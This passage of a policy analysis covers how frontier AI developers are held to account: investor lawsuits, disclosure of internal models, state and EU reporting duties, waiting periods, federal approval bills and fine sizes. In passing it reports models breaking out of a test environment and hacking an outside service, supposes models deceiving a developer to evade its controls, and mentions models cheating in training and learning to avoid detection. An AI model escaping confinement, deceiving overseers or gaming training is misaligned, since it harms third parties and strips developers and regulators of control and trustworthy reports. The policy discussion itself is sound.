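Investors can bring their own cases. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one that it had to include. They don't need to prove that the company meant to mislead them. For a claim in an interview or a system card, they usually have to rely on Rule 10b-5, a fraud rule, and show that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

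If a company sold $10 billion of shares, and the price fell 10% below the offer price when people learned that it had hidden a test result, investors could claim up to about $1 billion. This liability may be one reason Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for faster AI research, although METR's findings had also put pressure on it.

Securities law protects people who buy shares, not people a model might harm. A danger that would cost the company little may not count as important to investors. The law also encourages long, general warnings, because listing every possible disaster makes a company harder to sue.

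| Check | What it could detect | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | Abilities and weak safeguards that the developer overlooked | Dangers nobody tested for, and models the testers never saw |
| Auditors under the accord | Controls that have stopped working | Controls that work but are too weak |
| Illinois audits | Developers that break their own frameworks | Frameworks that ask too little |
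| Investor lawsuits | Misleading statements that affected the share price | Dangers that cost shareholders little |

### What could developers disclose about internal models?

People outside a company can't test a model they don't know exists. Charnock and colleagues proposed in April 2026 that developers report regularly on any model they use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, writing training data or testing other models. Their full list of what to report covers the models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They identified four items on it as the most useful for the least effort.

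| What the developer would disclose | What outsiders could learn | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which worrying behaviours it watches for, and how it would respond | Whether it has a plan for a misaligned model | Attackers or the model itself could learn how to avoid detection |
| How far internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones | Whether a dangerous ability exists before any release | Rivals could learn how far ahead it is |
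| What safeguards it applies to internal models | Whether they match the risk | The details could expose weaknesses |
| What share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews | How easily a model could tamper with its successors | A low figure could bring bad publicity |

A developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. It would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend confidential sharing especially for figures on computing, because if a company announced that it had moved many of its chips to internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same.

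Most of the work would come at the start, when a company has to list all its internal models and decide who reports on them. Later reports could reuse tests and documents it already produces. A company that has to publish whatever it finds may also look less closely for problems. Confidential reporting reduces that temptation but doesn't remove it, since the regulator will still see any bad findings.

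Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily verify such reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could be used against them later. This seems optimistic, because a record deters a false claim only if someone can eventually check the claim against the facts. For an internal model, that usually requires a leak, an accident or an outside evaluator.

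### What do the laws already require?

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to report to the state on risks from internal use. The EU's code of practice instead asks for a report on each model that describes how the developer uses it, including to develop other models. The code is a set of voluntary commitments that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | Internal use | Serious incidents |
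|---|---|---|
| California | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Within 15 days |
| New York, from 2027 | Confidential summary every three months | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Described in the model's report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) is the source for New York's deadline for reporting incidents. California and Illinois also require developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger.

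These duties leave developers a lot of discretion. In California, the developer must send "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law doesn't specify what the assessment has to cover. The developer can also replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable schedule" it chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

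The public learns much less. A developer in California or Illinois must publish a report on a model when deploying it, and the Illinois bill defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. A model like Anthropic's Model 2, which only staff use, would therefore need no public report of its own. The EU code has a similar gap, because developers prepare model reports before placing a model on the European market.

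The definition of an incident leaves out some worrying events too. Under the Illinois bill, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report it under these rules only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The federal AI task force has asked for more. In October it told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

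*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system that would include near misses. Developers would send details of their training runs only to the government, but share evidence of dangers with independent experts and with each other. A company would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own, which would give it a reason to take part. But a rival might speed up after reading about a dangerous ability, which confidential reports to defenders are meant to prevent.

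Employees may be the best source of information about models that outsiders can't see. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger, and Illinois requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. But the Illinois rules cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who notices a model cheating in training may not qualify, though other whistleblower laws might help. California removed contractors from its law's protections before passing it, and New York's law has no whistleblower rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

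### Would a waiting period help?

Better information doesn't remove the pressure to release a model early. Amodei proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he also called for outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training.

The wait would give testers far more time than they have had. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely, it set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment, according to Charnock and colleagues. The wait could also set research back fairly little. If a new model would make research 20% faster, a company that waited 75 days would lose about 15 days of progress, because its researchers would carry on with older models. If the new model would double their speed, the company would lose the full 75 days. Companies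 would therefore lose the most progress when a model speeds up research a lot, which is also when careful testing matters most.

A developer could get around a badly written rule by improving its model in small steps. Ten updates that each add 5% make a model about 63% better, but each might be too small to count as "much stronger". Regulators would also have to know what staff do with unreleased models, and they would need the evaluators inside the company to find out.

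The waiting period wouldn't stop a company from rushing out a model. A rival might then use that model for its own research while the developer waited, unless the rule also covered models bought from other companies. The waiting period would also achieve little if nobody could extend it, because the company could still decide to go ahead on day 61 even if the tests turned up a danger on day 60.

### Should a government be able to block a model?

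The US government has no general law that lets it approve or reject a frontier model. The executive order of June 2026 set up a review of up to 30 days before release, but the review was voluntary and gave officials no authority to stop a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Within days, the government still used export controls to force Anthropic's two best models offline.

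Several members of Congress want to replace such improvised measures with a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
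| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval required before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

The MONITOR Act deals with release pressure most directly, because a company can't launch early to beat a rival if both need permission to release. The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that a company doesn't release, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A developer that replaced its main model as quickly as GPT-5 was replaced would do so about four times in that period.

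Regulators would make mistakes. Suppose they review 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and their tests catch 90% of dangerous models but also flag 10% of safe ones. On average, they would block 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about two-thirds of blocked models would be safe. If each wrongly blocked model cost its developer $0.9 billion, the upper estimate for a 60-day delay to GPT-5, the yearly cost would be about $1.7 billion. The reviews would be worth that cost if the dangerous model would otherwise cause more than about $1.9 billion of harm. This calculation leaves out customers' losses from the delays and the benefit of developers testing more carefully because they expect a review.

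### Political incentives and large companies

A developer under pressure to earn revenue may judge its own model too kindly, but officials could be biased too. They could be too cautious, because they get the blame if they approve a model that causes a disaster, while few people notice the benefits of a model they delayed. They could also be too lenient, because governments want economic growth and military uses for AI. And they could use their power over releases as leverage. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court in April 2026, and if it had also been deciding whether the company could release Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have found it hard to refuse officials' demands.

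Congress could limit this by making the regulator publish its criteria, decide by a deadline and give reasons that a court can review. The order against Anthropic met few of these conditions, at least in public. But a regulator couldn't publish reasons that included instructions for an attack, so judges might have to examine some evidence in private.

The charge of regulatory capture applies to these rules too. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws". Compliance costs would burden smaller companies most. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate.

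The revenue limit spares start-ups this cost, but a company below it could build a very dangerous model and never face an audit. The state laws also apply only to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and a developer could stay below that by distilling a larger model. A rule based on what a model can do would close both gaps, though someone would have to test small companies' models to find out which ones it covered. Public funding for those tests would answer much of the objection about cost.

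### Is a $1 million fine enough?

A company that breaks California's law faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models. The table compares these fines with GPT-5's estimated gross profit of about $16 million a day.

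| Maximum fine | Amount | Time for GPT-5 to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| State laws, first violation | $1 million | 1.5 hours |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 4.6 hours |
| Earlier version of California's bill | $10 million | 15 hours |
| EU, 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue | $393 million | 25 days |

The developer in the earlier example would save $300 million by hiding a borderline test result. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to be caught, and an attorney general would have to prove 300 separate violations to cancel the gain. With a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion to deter it.

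The other consequences of getting caught can be much more expensive. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If proof that it had lied about a danger lowered that valuation by 1%, its investors would lose $12.5 billion. Banks and hospitals might also drop a supplier they no longer trusted. This threat is weaker if customers have no better alternative, or if every developer has a similar record.

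A court order can stop sales of a product as well as punish its maker. If a judge had halted sales of GPT-5 for one week, OpenAI would have lost about $110 million in gross profit, and it would have risked heavier penalties by disobeying. The penalty sections of the California and Illinois laws provide only for fines, so an attorney general seeking such an order would probably need to use another law, such as one against deceptive business practices. Members of the public can't sue under the Illinois or New York laws, but Californian employees who suffer retaliation can go to court, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

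A developer can also lose access to things it needs, such as government contracts, foreign markets or a cloud partner's chips. Anthropic paid no fine in June 2026, but it couldn't sell its two best models for 19 days. Such a halt in sales is a much stronger deterrent than a $1 million fine, but the government could impose it just as easily on a company that had told the truth.

Even a small fine can lead to these larger losses. The state has to bring a case to collect the fine, and its lawyers can demand internal emails and test results. If those show that the company knew its public statement was false, investors can use the same evidence in a lawsuit worth far more than the fine.
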